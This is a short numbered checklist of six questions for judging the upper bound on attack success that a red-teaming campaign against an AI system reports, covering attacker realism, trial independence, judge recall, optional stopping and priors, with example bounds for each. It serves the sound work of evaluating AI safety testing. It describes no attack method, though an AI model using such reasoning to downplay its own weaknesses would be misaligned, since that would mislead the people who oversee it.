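1. Do real attackers use the methods that the testers used, against the same system? If not, the campaign may set no limit below 100%.
2. How many independent trials were there? The bound is 5.8% if each tester counts as one trial, 45% if everyone relied on the same five methods, and 95% if the whole campaign was one adaptive search.
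3. How many attempts did testers make against the final version? If only the last 100 count, the bound is 3.0%.
4. How many real successes would the judge miss? The bound is 0.52% if the judge caught 80 of 100 known successes, and 2.8% if it catches only 11% of them.
5. Could the organisers stop when they liked, or choose among campaigns? A bound that allows for stopping at any time is 0.99%, and one that allows for picking the best of twenty campaigns is 0.60%.
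6. What are the confidence level and the prior? The bound at 99% confidence is 0.46%. If the published figure is a credible bound of zero, the prior probably put weight on a rate of exactly zero, and the Neyman bound from the same counts is still 0.30%.
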